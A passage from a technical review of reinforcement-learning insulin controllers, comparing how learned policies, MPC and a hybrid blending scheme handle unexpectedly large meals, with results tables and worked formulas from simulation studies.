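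Both learned policies use soft actor-critic (SAC). The fully trained policy learned on the same patient it was tested on, with as much simulated data as it needed. The adapted policy learned first on a group of other patients, then on about six days of data from the new patient (roughly 1,700 sensor readings and 18 meals). During adaptation, the program first continues training on the new patient's data alone. It then uses the stored records from the earlier patients, giving more weight to those that resemble the new patient's. If few of them do, a penalty keeps the network close to its earlier settings. A developer would want a method like this because nobody can spend years training a policy on a real person.

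A run counts as a failure if glucose goes below 39 or above 400 mg/dL. The table gives the results on the large meals, with standard deviations for time below 70 mg/dL.

| Controller | Meals | Below 70 mg/dL | Below 54 mg/dL | In range | Above 250 mg/dL | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | Announced | 1.1 ± 3.4% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Fully trained SAC | Announced | 1.4 ± 3.9% | 0.1% | 82.9% | 0.8% | 0% |
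| Adapted SAC | Announced | 1.9 ± 5.4% | 0.8% | 80.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| MPC | Unannounced | 0.1 ± 0.6% | 0.0% | 57.8% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Fully trained SAC | Unannounced | 0.5 ± 1.9% | 0.1% | 60.3% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Adapted SAC | Unannounced | 10.3 ± 23.4% | 9.0% | 51.5% | 9.8% | 20% |

The study focuses on a hybrid controller that mixes MPC with learned policies. On these meals, glucose spent about as little time below 70 mg/dL under the hybrid as under MPC alone.

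### A slight effect after full training

With announced meals, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for about 40 minutes of the two days under the fully trained policy, compared with 32 minutes under MPC. With unannounced meals, it was below 70 mg/dL for 14 minutes under the policy and 3 minutes under MPC. Lv and colleagues mark only the difference with announced meals as statistically significant. No run failed, and glucose spent very little of the low time below 54 mg/dL.

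Distribution shift explains at most part of this. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.0% for both controllers on the familiar meals. On the larger meals, when announced, it rose to 1.1% for MPC and 1.4% for the learned policy. MPC isn't trained on meals, so distribution shift can't explain its increase. It probably had more lows because of the calculated bolus, which both controllers receive and which is much bigger for a 100 g meal. The learned policy's increase was about 0.3 percentage points larger than MPC's, and that difference could come from the policy's unfamiliarity with the meals.

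Time in range also fell for both controllers when unannounced meals were large. MPC dropped from 77.4% on the familiar schedule to 57.8% on the large one, and the learned policy dropped from 81.8% to 60.3%. The learned policy lost only about two points more than MPC, so most of its loss comes from the difficulty of covering 100 g of carbohydrate without warning. It still had more time in range than MPC on the large unannounced meals, but that difference is not marked as significant. With announced meals, it had significantly more time in range than MPC and less than half as much time above 250 mg/dL. A clinician might well accept eight extra minutes of mild low glucose over two days in exchange for those improvements.

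The comparison also depends on how good the MPC is. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, object that it relies on a linear model of glucose and insulin, which misses some of the body's dynamics. A controller with a more accurate model might have handled the large meals better and made the learned policy look worse by comparison.

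### A severe effect after brief adaptation

The adapted policy did much worse when it had to infer the large meals. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 10.3% of the time, or about five hours in two days, compared with three minutes under MPC. It was below 54 mg/dL for 9.0% of the time, nine times the limit in the consensus roadmap that Isaacs summarises. Forty of the 200 runs failed. A run can fail because glucose is too high or too low. The adapted policy spent no more time above 250 mg/dL than MPC, which had no failures, so most of the failed runs probably ended in very low glucose.

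This harm did not appear in tests with ordinary meals. On the familiar schedule, the adapted policy spent no time below 70 mg/dL and had more time in range than MPC, 80.0% against 77.4% with unannounced meals. On the randomly varied schedule, it again spent no time below 70 mg/dL, and its time in range was 79.8% against 77.0% for MPC. Anyone who tested it only on these two schedules would have concluded that it was safe and somewhat better than MPC.

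When meals were unannounced, unfamiliar meals and brief training on the patient did far more harm together than separately. The briefly adapted policy spent no time below 70 mg/dL on familiar meals, and the fully trained policy spent 0.5% of the time below that level on large ones. With the adapted policy and large meals together, the figure was 10.3%. One plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the adapted policy had learned only roughly how strongly insulin acts in the new patient, which matters more when doses are large.

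Announcing the meals removed most of the problem, cutting time below 70 mg/dL to 1.9% and failures to one run. This is probably because the calculator then supplies the meal insulin, leaving less for the policy to do. For the fully trained policy, however, announcements raised time in low glucose from 0.5% to 1.4% while greatly increasing time in range.

### A few patients may account for most of the harm

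The average of 10.3% has a standard deviation of 23.4 points. Because time below 70 mg/dL cannot be negative, a spread this wide means that a minority of runs had a great deal of low glucose and most had little or none. For example, the average and standard deviation would both match if 16% of the runs had spent about 63% of their time below 70 mg/dL and the rest none. The failure rate also fits this pattern. Two patients who failed in all 20 of their runs would produce a rate of exactly 20%, but so would many other combinations, and Lv and colleagues do not break the numbers down by patient.

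The paper reports that glucose was below 54 mg/dL for 9.0 ± 9.0% of the time and below 70 mg/dL for 10.3 ± 23.4%. Either the 9.0% average or its standard deviation is almost certainly a misprint, because the averages leave only 1.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL, too little to explain the much larger spread below 70. The amount of clinically serious low glucose is therefore less certain than the total, but the 40 failed runs still make it likely that much of the low glucose was serious.

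Pooling the results makes the danger even harder to notice, because the adapted policy's time below 70 mg/dL averages only 2.0% across all three schedules and both kinds of meal.

A later study of a different kind of controller also found that harm was concentrated in some patients. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses MPC to plan each dose but forecasts glucose with a neural network trained on recorded data. In normal conditions, time below 70 mg/dL averaged 3.8% across ten virtual patients and 11.0% among the worst-affected patients. An unannounced 90 g meal raised these averages to 6.9% and 20.6%. Random loss of 5% of the sensor readings harmed the worst-affected patients more than the meal did, with their average reaching 37.4%. The network's training data may have included meals as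 large as 90 g, so this result is better evidence about which patients large meals harm than about distribution shift.

### How large the meals were

Many people eat 100 g of carbohydrate in one meal, although Lv and colleagues describe their large meals as extreme. In the 301 labelled meals that CiplaMed summarises, 100 g is only about one standard deviation above the average. The adapted policy therefore failed on meals that a real user could eat every week.

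The experiment also tested only one larger meal size, so it can't show whether the problem starts at 70 g or at 95 g, or how the fully trained policy would handle 150 g. That policy's small excess of low glucose at 100 g would probably be larger at 150 g, because dosing errors tend to grow with the dose, but nobody appears to have measured it. A series of runs that raised the meal by 10 g at a time would answer both questions for a given policy with little extra work.

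### A policy trained by imitation

An earlier test of unfamiliar eating habits gave a milder result. In *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) trained a network to copy another controller instead of using reinforcement learning. During training, an MPC controller with access to the simulated patient's full internal state calculated the best dose in each situation, and the network learned to give the same dose from sensor readings, past doses and meal information.

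The network was trained on one virtual patient, whose diet was then changed. Snacks became more frequent and grew from 5–25 g to 15–30 g, and all eating moved two hours later. The main meals stayed the same size. The simulations covered 90 days on each diet for the training patient, a version of that patient whose body varied over time, and a group of different patients.

| Test patients | Below 70 mg/dL, training diet | Below 70 mg/dL, changed diet | In range, training diet | In range, changed diet |
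|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patient | 0.13% | 0.35% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Training patient, varying body | 0.05% | 0.67% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Group of different patients | 0.04% | 0.00% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy generalises well to the new diet. The time-in-range results support this, but the low glucose readings are slightly less reassuring. In both tests on the training patient, the average daily minimum glucose fell from about 82 to 76 mg/dL, a highly significant difference. Time below 70 mg/dL also rose significantly when the patient's body varied. These changes are towards hypoglycaemia, but they are too small to harm anyone.

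The test was also easy. The largest snack was only 5 g bigger than the largest in training, and the policy receives the carbohydrate content of each meal 150 minutes in advance. It therefore never has to infer a meal from the glucose curve, which the adapted policy in the study by Lv and colleagues failed to do.

Another comparison in the paper shows how much harm unfamiliar situations can do. When the network trained only on situations that the MPC controller had reached, it kept glucose in range 17% of the time. Small errors in its doses had moved glucose to levels that the training examples did not cover, where the network's doses got worse. When Chen and colleagues gradually included situations caused by the network's own doses, while keeping the number of examples the same, time in range rose to 80%. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem on ordinary meals because the policy trains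 on the results of its own doses, but it does not avoid the problem after meals larger than any in training.

*Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose*, a 2023 simulation study, tested another kind of unfamiliar meal by leaving out 10% of meal boluses at random. One trained policy's time in range dropped by roughly 3%. This is weak evidence about very large meals, because the meals that missed a bolus were normal ones.

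### Most tests use familiar meals

Studies rarely test a policy on meals larger than those in training. In *G2P2C* (2024), Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues complain that learned controllers have relied on small meals. In the doctoral thesis behind that work, *Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems to Automate Treatment in Type 1 Diabetes* (2023), Hettiarachchi calls for stress tests with realistic, carbohydrate-heavy meals.

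G2P2C is a controller for unannounced meals. It adds two stages to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. In the first stage, the network also learns to predict the next glucose reading. Once its predictions are accurate enough, the second stage uses them to simulate several ways the next half-hour could go from each stored situation, and adjusts the policy towards the first dose of the best simulation. On simulated adults, G2P2C kept glucose in range 72.7% of the time. It failed on 1.6% of test days, compared with 2.8% for plain PPO, where failure means glucose below 39 or above 600 mg/dL.

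Its training meals are large for the field, with lunches of up to 100 g and dinners of up to 110 g. The test meals of 40, 80 and 60 g all fall within the training ranges, so the test doesn't show how the controller handles unfamiliar meal sizes, although it is a demanding test of control without meal announcements.

| Study | Meals in training | Meals in testing | Test meals larger than in training? |
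|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Random; dinner averages 81 g for a 70 kg man | New draws from the same generator | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Breakfast 40–60 g, lunch 70–110 g, dinner 55–75 g, snacks 5–25 g | Same main meals, snacks 15–30 g | Snacks only |
| Lv and colleagues | Range not given | 45, 60 and 60 g; then 85, 100 and 100 g | Yes, on the second schedule |
| Hettiarachchi and colleagues | Breakfast 30–60 g, lunch 70–100 g, dinner 50–110 g | 40, 80 and 60 g | No |

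The 100 g lunch was new to the policies of Lv and colleagues, but it would have been within the training range for two of the other studies. Whether a meal is out of distribution therefore depends on the meals used to train the policy, and readers can't tell how hard a test was if the paper doesn't report them.

Daily carbohydrate totals can mislead in the same way. Hettiarachchi and colleagues call 180 g a day challenging and list an earlier controller by Lim and colleagues as tested at the same total, but that controller's patients ate it in five meals of 20 to 50 g, none of them large. Hettiarachchi and colleagues also class the work of Fox and colleagues as low in carbohydrate, although its meal generator gives a 70 kg man 191 g a day.

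The G2P2C experiments also give reason for caution about the good result for fully trained SAC. The SAC policies that Hettiarachchi and colleagues trained for comparison failed on 59% of test days for adults and 82% for adolescents, with meals from inside the training range. Fox and colleagues had far fewer failures with the same algorithm, and Lv and colleagues had none in their fully trained policies. Differences in reward, network design or length of training could explain the gap. One well-trained SAC policy's near-normal behaviour at 100 g is therefore weak evidence that another would do the same.

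## The case for training on a wider range of meals

The simplest explanation for the failures on large meals is that the policies were never trained on them, and the obvious remedy is to include such meals in training. A simulator can produce a 150 g dinner as easily as a 60 g one, and a simulated overdose harms no patient. The remedy also adds nothing to the pump, such as a second controller to maintain or an alarm threshold to tune, and the policy keeps the early response to meals that gave it an advantage over PID.

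Training on a wider range of meals will probably help, at least in simulation. A large meal in the UVA/Padova simulator produces roughly a scaled-up version of a small meal's absorption curve, so the policy mainly has to learn how far to scale the dose. The imitation-learning experiment by Chen and colleagues also showed that a network can gain a lot from training examples that cover more situations.

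### Putting rare meals into training

Training on a wider range of meals is a form of domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws conditions at random from wide ranges at the start of each episode. These conditions can include the patient's insulin sensitivity, the sensor error, the speed of absorption, and the size and time of each meal. A policy can't do well by fitting one set of conditions, so it has to learn doses that work across the ranges.

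Even when the ranges are realistic, random draws produce few rare meals. A dinner that occurs once in 1,000 would appear about six times in a training run of 5,700 dinners, like that of Fox and colleagues. A developer can oversample such dinners by drawing them more often than people eat them. If one dinner in 20 were drawn evenly from the range of 100 to 250 g, the same run would include about 285 of these dinners.

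Oversampling helps because training maximises average reward, and a rare disaster can have little effect on an average. Suppose a policy does well except that once in 100 days, a huge dinner leads to an hour at 30 mg/dL, where the Magni risk is about 129. Averaged over all 2,400 hours, that hour adds only 0.05 to the risk. The policies of Fox and colleagues had a median risk of 6.50, so a change of 0.05 would be hard to notice, even though the event could kill someone.

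### Fewer catastrophic failures in simulation

The best evidence for varied training comes from Fox and colleagues, who trained controllers for seven hard-to-control patients with and without a new random seed at every restart of the simulator. The seed is a number that fixes all of the simulator's random draws, here the meal schedule and the sensor noise. Using new seeds cut catastrophic failures, defined as runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, from 2.05% of runs to 0.15%.

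This is only indirect evidence for training on more varied meals. The new seeds drew meals from the same narrow generator, so the policy saw new combinations of ordinary meals but no very large ones. The seeds also varied the sensor noise, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the meals. One patient, adult#009, accounted for much of the difference.

Two other measures in the study, the penalty for extreme glucose levels and the choice of which network to keep, reduced failures at least as much. The choice of network had the larger effect because performance rose and fell sharply during training. After each training round, Fox and colleagues tested the policy on ten extra days of simulated data, called validation data. When they kept the network from the last round, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they kept the one with the lowest average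 risk on the validation data, nearly a fifth still did. When they discarded every network that had let glucose fall below 30 or rise above 1,000 mg/dL in validation and chose the lowest-risk network from the rest, the failure rate dropped to 0.07%, or about six runs in 9,000.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) trained a similar soft actor-critic policy but kept the final network rather than selecting the best version. They found that 13.3% of test runs reached glucose levels below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. They kept the final network because a controller that goes on learning in a real patient has no simulator in which to pick its best version.

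Selection can only remove policies that fail on the validation meals. Ten days of validation contain about 28 main meals, all from the ordinary generator. Adding a few 150 g dinners to those days would take almost no extra work and would help reject policies that handle such large meals badly, even if the training meals stayed the same.

Fox and colleagues also trained three policies per patient from different random starts. When they kept only the best of the three, failures fell from 0.07% to zero. This drop could be due to chance, because the best policies were tested on only 3,000 runs. At the original failure rate, that many runs would produce about two failures on average, with a 13% chance of none.

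### How much testing a rare failure needs

Fox and colleagues found 20 failures in 9,000 ten-day runs of their adapted policies, a rate of 0.22%. The 12-year subset, which contained about 450 runs, had none. At that rate, 450 runs would produce one failure on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 1,350 runs, or 37 years of simulated time.

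With three-day runs, the count fell to five failures, but the rate per simulated day was similar, at about one failure in 5,400 days with the short runs and one in 4,500 with the long ones. Fox and colleagues conclude that longer runs fail more often, but this may be mostly because longer runs gave the policy more days on which to fail.

A developer would still learn almost nothing about a 150 g dinner from longer tests with the same meal generator, because it would produce one for the 70 kg man only about once every half a million simulated years. A tester can instead set the dinner to 150 g by hand and simulate a single evening.

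### Uncertain meals and timid doses

One objection to wider training is that it could make the policy too cautious. If the patient doesn't announce a meal, the policy often can't tell at first how large it is. Suppose that half an hour into a meal, the glucose curve fits 60 g and 100 g equally well. In the adult from the earlier examples, glucose rises by 3.6 mg/dL per uncovered gram and would settle at 130 mg/dL after a correct dose. A dose for 80 g would take glucose to 58 mg/dL after the smaller meal, with a Magni risk of 41, and to 202 mg/dL after the larger one, with a risk of 7. If both meals are equally likely, the dose with the lowest average risk covers only about 66 g.

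A policy trained on both meals should therefore choose a dose closer to what the smaller one needs, because low glucose is much worse than high glucose. After the larger meal, that dose alone would leave glucose at about 250 mg/dL. A good policy would also give part of the insulin early and add more as the glucose curve becomes clearer. But it would probably lose some of the early response that made the learned policies better than PID.

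Heavy oversampling can cause the opposite problem. If nine out of ten such curves in training come from the 100 g meal, the best dose covers about 80 g, and the person who ate 60 g ends up at 58 mg/dL. A developer can correct for this by weighting the training records. If large meals are ten times as common in training as in life, each of their records counts a tenth as much. The policy still trains on many large meals, but it learns realistic odds. But full correction also restores the original average, in which a rare disaster hardly counts, so the developer must decide how much extra weight to give rare emergencies.

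Penalties can also lead a policy to give too little insulin. One simulated adolescent in the study by Fox and colleagues, adolescent#002, can go ten days without insulin and stay below 1,000 mg/dL, so giving none reliably avoided the penalty of 100,000. The policies trained on this patient soon learned never to deliver insulin and stopped trying other doses, which left glucose above 180 mg/dL 97% of the time. Starting from a policy already trained on another patient cut that figure to 39%. A developer who added harsh penalties for overdoses after huge meals would need to watch for the same behaviour.

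### One policy for many bodies and meals

A more ambitious approach varies the patients as well as the meals and trains a single policy for everyone. Milton and Lieck presented such a policy in *Fully-Automated Patient-Agnostic Diabetes Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It needs neither meal announcements nor tuning to the patient. A 2026 preprint, *Zero-shot automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes*, develops the idea further with a controller called DPARC. "Zero-shot" means that the controller works on a new patient without training on that patient's data.

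DPARC uses the last 24 hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to infer how the patient's body is responding. It can start after one hour of data by filling in the missing history with neutral values. The long window should help with very large meals, whose effects can last longer than the four-hour history that Fox and colleagues use.

The preprint tests one frozen policy, whose network no longer changes, in simulation. The meals are unannounced and vary at random in timing, carbohydrate and absorption, and the simulated patients sometimes skip one. The policy adapted to new patients within an hour. Its time in range was higher than that of a learned policy that receives the patient's total daily insulin, and close to that of a model trained fully on the individual. The network's internal values also correlated with insulin sensitivity and with the concentration of insulin in the blood.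 A controller needs this information to judge how much of its recent insulin has yet to act, one of the estimates likely to go wrong after a huge meal.

The preprint also reports supervised tests in pigs, in which DPARC kept time in range high with unannounced meals and no manual set-up. A living animal is a harder test than a simulator because its gut and metabolism don't follow the equations the policy trained on. But insulin acts faster in pigs than in people, so a late response to a meal is easier to correct. The preprint describes the work as a preclinical proof of concept, with human trials needed next.

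Judging how much DPARC helps with very large meals requires knowing the largest meal in its training and how long glucose stays below 70 and 54 mg/dL after meals of that size. Training on random meal sizes does not protect against a 150 g dinner if the largest size sampled is 90 g. DPARC's main results are for time in range, which can look good even when a few patients have seriously low glucose.

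A frozen policy does avoid the risk that training on a new patient's data will introduce failures. When Fox and colleagues adapted a policy to a new patient, it had no catastrophic failures before it trained on that patient's data. The failure rate rose to 0.5% of runs after about 100 days of data and ended at 0.22%. Fox and colleagues suggest that training on the individual may have made the doses too aggressive. The briefly adapted policy in the 2023 large-meal test, which failed in a fifth of its runs with unannounced large meals, may have had a similar problem. But with no data from the patient, the policy's median risk was 10.31, worse than PID's 8.86.

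### What a wider simulation still leaves out

Training can't cover every situation. Ten meal sizes, five absorption speeds, five starting glucose levels, five amounts of insulin on board and five levels of insulin sensitivity already make 6,250 combinations, more than the number of dinners in a full training run. The policy doesn't need to be trained on every combination, because networks are fairly good at filling gaps between similar examples, but they are much less reliable outside the range of their training. For meal size alone, that range is easy to widen, because hardly anyone eats more than 300 g of carbohydrate at one sitting.

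Making the simulated large meals realistic is harder, because the UVA/Padova simulator leaves out the slower emptying of a large meal from a human stomach. A policy trained on thousands of simulated 150 g dinners could learn to recognise them by a very steep rise in glucose. In a real person, glucose might rise less steeply and for much longer, so the policy could mistake the dinner for a smaller one. Varying the absorption speed, as the DPARC preprint does, should reduce this problem if the variations include these slower, longer rises.

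*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, a study from the company Diabeloop, objects more broadly that reinforcement learning in a simulator deliberately overfits the policy to that simulator, which is most dangerous in unusual cases that the simulator describes badly. Its example is a learned policy that kept basal insulin low while glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL after a meal. Glucose always came down again after meals in the training simulator, so training may not have rewarded the policy for giving more insulin. In a real patient, the same behaviour could leave glucose high for hours. Training on more simulated meals would not correct this kind of error, because the simulator would repeat it in every meal.

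Researchers in other fields have reached a similar view. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), which concerns systems such as autonomous vehicles, finds that domain randomisation typically reduces performance somewhat or leaves safety risks when the real system behaves in ways the simulator does not model.

### Learning from recorded doses

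The Diabeloop study therefore trains on records from real patients. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded situations, doses and results, and never tries a dose of its own during training. This protects patients while the policy is still poor. But if the critic overrates a dose that isn't in the records, the actor moves towards that dose, and no new experience corrects the error.

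Offline algorithms deal with this by keeping the policy close to the recorded doses. TD3-BC, short for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient with behavioural cloning, trains the policy to maximise

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the dose the patient received, π(s) is the policy's dose, Q is the critic's estimate of future reward, and λ is the weight on that estimate. If the recorded dose was 2 units, the penalty is 0.25 for a proposal of 2.5 units and 9 for a proposal of 5, so training favors a large departure from the recorded dose only if the critic predicts a large benefit.

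Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a term to the critic's training that lowers its estimates for doses that are not in the records and raises them for doses that are. A third method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains another network to generate doses similar to the recorded ones. The policy then chooses among these doses, with small adjustments.

Emerson and colleagues compared all three on the 30 simulated patients. For each patient, they collected 208 days of data from a tuned PID controller, with random variation added to its basal doses and a 10% error in the carbohydrate counts. The policies then set the basal insulin, and a calculator set the meal boluses.

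| Controller | In range | Below 70 mg/dL | Runs below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| SAC, final network | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC gave the best balance. CQL had the least hypoglycemia, but it kept glucose in range less of the time than the PID controller it learned from, and only 44.2% of the time in children. So a method that avoids unfamiliar doses can also give too little insulin.

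Emerson and colleagues also tested irregular meals, raising the standard deviation of mealtimes from zero to 30 and then 60 minutes. TD3-BC still had at least 3.7 percentage points more time in range than PID at every setting. With perfectly regular meals and no snacks, TD3-BC had even more time in range, but its time below 70 mg/dL rose by 0.2 points. Emerson and colleagues suggest that such regular data had too little variety to learn from. That would support varied training, although the 0.2-point increase is no larger than its margin of error.

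These tests varied when people ate but not how much. The policy also had an estimate of the carbohydrate still being absorbed, so it never had to infer a meal from glucose alone. Another experiment is more relevant to the danger of excess insulin. When the simulated patients overestimated their carbohydrate by 40% and so took too much bolus insulin, TD3-BC spent 0.6 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than PID.

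The recorded doses also have to be good. TD3-BC trained on data from the 20th-best PID setting still did better than the controller that had produced the data. But its time in range was 13.2 points lower than when it was trained on the best setting's data, and its time below 70 mg/dL was 8.1 points higher. Emerson and colleagues say they can't guarantee what the policy will do in any given scenario, and they recommend extra safeguards.

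### Meals that the records don't contain

Penalizing departures from recorded doses constrains the policy only in situations like the recorded ones. TD3-BC's penalty compares the policy's dose with the dose the patient received in the same situation. If no one in the data ate 150 g, training never makes that comparison for a 150 g meal, and the network has to extrapolate a dose just as it would after ordinary reinforcement learning. CQL has the same limitation because its training corrects the critic only in recorded situations.

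Records from real life have the advantage of including large meals. If each user eats three meals of 150 g a year, 1,000 users supply 3,000 examples, with real digestion and real sensor errors. But the doses come from the existing controller and from users who may have misjudged the meal, so the policy would learn to stay near doses that might have been wrong. In the Diabeloop study, a cautious calculator, rather than the learned policy, gives the boluses for announced meals, including large ones. The policy can deliver at most 10 units an hour, and the system stops all insulin when a simple forecast predicts that glucose will fall too low.

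Recent work on conservative learning has kept to ordinary meal sizes. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises people once an hour whether to take a bolus or eat something. The simulator for each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes was a network trained on that person's own records to predict glucose. The best policy combined CQL with imitation of recorded actions and reached 85.5% time in range. Its pattern of actions was also close to the patients' own, with a similarity of 0.87, where 1 is identical.

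The simulated main meals in that study average 65 g and never exceed 100 g. Raising the limit would be easy but might not help much, because the simulator is itself a trained network. A meal larger than almost any in the person's records would be out of distribution for the simulator too, so the policy would be trained on unreliable glucose forecasts.

Preparing the records for training can remove more information. Hospital data arrive at irregular times, and many studies average them into fixed blocks of several hours, which is called temporal resampling. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured the effect in the UVA/Padova simulator. They recorded 10 million steps from a trained controller, prepared the data in several ways, and trained CQL and a related offline method on each version. Both methods clearly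 outperformed the controller that produced the data when the original timing was kept. They did worse with two-hour averages, and worse again with four-hour averages.

Averaging data over time flattens the short, large doses that matter most after a big meal. Ten minutes at the highest rate in this set-up delivers 5 units, but averaged over a four-hour block, that becomes a steady 1.25 units an hour. Averaging can even reverse the order of events. In one example from Frost and colleagues, the patient ate and then received more insulin, but the averaged data showed the insulin first. Pump controllers can mostly avoid the problem because pumps and sensors record every few minutes, so the data don't need averaging.

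Developers who can't test a new policy on patients often estimate its performance from the records used to train it, a practice called off-policy evaluation. On the averaged data, these estimates predicted improvements of 1.5 to 3 times for policies that actually did no better than the original controller, or did worse. The evaluation used the same distorted data as the training, so it couldn't reveal the distortion. For the same reason, an evaluation on records without large meals can't show how a policy would handle one.

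Data cleaning can also remove the unusual cases that such a policy most needs. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) assembled about 376,000 insulin decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients. Frost and Harris treated changes of more than 5.5 units an hour as outliers and excluded them from the training decisions to keep policies within a safer range. This is a reasonable precaution, but a policy trained on these decisions has no examples of larger changes, even for patients who needed them.

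## The case for falling back on a model-based controller when learned policies disagree

However wide the range of meals used in training, someone will eventually eat a meal outside it. Supporters of a fallback therefore want the controller to detect when its readings differ from those in training, and then to rely less on the learned policy and more on model predictive control (MPC), whose model of the body still applies after a large meal. When MPC makes an error on an unannounced meal, it usually gives too little insulin, which is safer than giving too much.

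Lv and colleagues built a controller on this principle, called HyCPAP (hybrid control policy for the artificial pancreas). They train several policies and treat a wide spread in the policies' doses as a sign that a meal is unfamiliar. Policies trained on the same meals should give similar doses for those meals, but nothing in training forces their doses to match for other meals.

### Getting several policies from one network

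The simplest way to get several policies is to train a deep ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights. Their outputs often differ a lot on unfamiliar inputs, but four networks take four times the computation and memory of one. Monte Carlo dropout needs less of both because it trains a single network, switching off a random selection of its units at each step. Units are still switched off at random after training, so repeated runs on the same input give different outputs. But every unit is trained to work with all the others, so the outputs tend to be similar and understate the uncertainty.

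HyCPAP uses a compromise called Masksembles. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for image recognition. The developer fixes a small number of masks before training. Each mask keeps some of a layer's units and switches off the rest, so each defines a smaller network that shares some weights with the others. During training, the program picks a mask at random for each example. In use, it runs the network once per mask.

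The developer also controls how much the masks overlap. If each mask keeps a random 100 of a layer's 200 units, two masks share about 50 of the roughly 150 units they keep between them, an overlap of about one third. As the overlap increases, the networks behave less like a deep ensemble and more like a single network.

Durasov and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher for images from classes that were absent from training. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random unfamiliar example gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Masksembles and a deep ensemble both scored 0.94, dropout scored 0.92, and an ordinary single network scored 0.91, so having several networks improved detection only slightly on these images. Masksembles took 16 minutes to train and the deep ensemble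 took 40.

In HyCPAP, each mask produces a separate soft actor-critic policy with its own mean dose and variance. During training, the program draws doses from the combined distribution of all the policies, stores the results together, and uses them to update every policy. The policies therefore have different masks but learn from the same patient, meals and past doses.

### Blending the learned dose with the MPC dose

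For M policies with mean doses μ_m and variances σ²_m, the ensemble's mean and variance are

μ_E = (1/M) × Σ μ_m

σ²_E = (1/M) × Σ (σ²_m + μ²_m) − μ²_E

The variance of the ensemble's dose is the average of the policies' own variances plus the variance of their mean doses around the ensemble mean. Only the second term measures disagreement among the policies. The first comes from the randomness each policy uses to try out different doses during training, and it need not be larger after an unfamiliar meal.

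MPC gives a single dose with no variance. Lv and colleagues treat this dose as the mean of a normal (Gaussian) distribution and set its variance by hand. They then multiply this distribution by the ensemble's, which produces another normal distribution with mean

μ_blend = (μ_E × σ²_MPC + μ_MPC × σ²_E) / (σ²_MPC + σ²_E)

The formula weights each dose by the other's variance, so a larger ensemble variance moves the blend towards MPC.

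Suppose the MPC dose is 4, in arbitrary units, with a variance of 1. Two learned policies both give 8, each with a variance of 1. The ensemble mean is 8, the ensemble variance is 1, and the blend is 6, halfway between the MPC dose and the ensemble mean. If the policies instead give 5 and 11, the mean is still 8, but their disagreement adds 9 to the variance, raising it to 10. The blend is then (8 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 11, or about 4.4, which is close to the MPC dose.

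The result depends heavily on the variance the developer chooses for MPC.

| MPC variance | Blend when the policies propose 8 and 8 | Blend when the policies propose 5 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 5.1 |

If the MPC variance is low, the controller stays near MPC even when the policies agree, and the patient loses much of the benefit of the learned policies. If it is high, the policies keep considerable influence even when they disagree. The formulas do not raise the MPC variance when MPC's forecast is poor, as it will be during an unannounced meal.

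The blend also never becomes pure MPC. If the MPC variance is 1, MPC gets 99% of the weight only when the ensemble variance reaches 99. Two policies would have to propose doses almost 20 units apart to produce that variance.

### When the policies agree on a wrong dose

Checking for disagreement gives no protection if all the policies make the same mistake. Suppose MPC proposes the correct dose, 4 units, and both policies propose 12. The policies' variance is still 1, so they keep half the weight and the blend is 8 units, twice the correct dose. The formula ignores the distance between the learned dose and the MPC dose, so two policies that agree on 12 have as much influence as two that agree on 5. If each policy's own variance were 0.25 instead of 1, they would have 80% of the weight and the blend would be 10.4 units.

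A shared mistake is quite plausible after a very large meal. If each policy has learned to raise the dose with meal size up to the largest training meal and then level off, they will all underdose a larger meal by a similar amount. A very steep rise in glucose could also push every policy to the maximum dose, where their disagreement would be zero.

The multiplication rule came from robotics. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) derives it by assuming that the two controllers estimate the right action independently. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (2021) uses it for robots that move from simulated obstacles to very different real ones. The independence assumption is doubtful for insulin because MPC and the learned policies receive the same glucose readings and both lack the carbohydrate content of an unannounced meal.

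If the estimates were independent, combining them would make the dose more certain, and the formula for the blend's variance assumes as much:

σ²_blend = (σ²_MPC × σ²_E) / (σ²_MPC + σ²_E)

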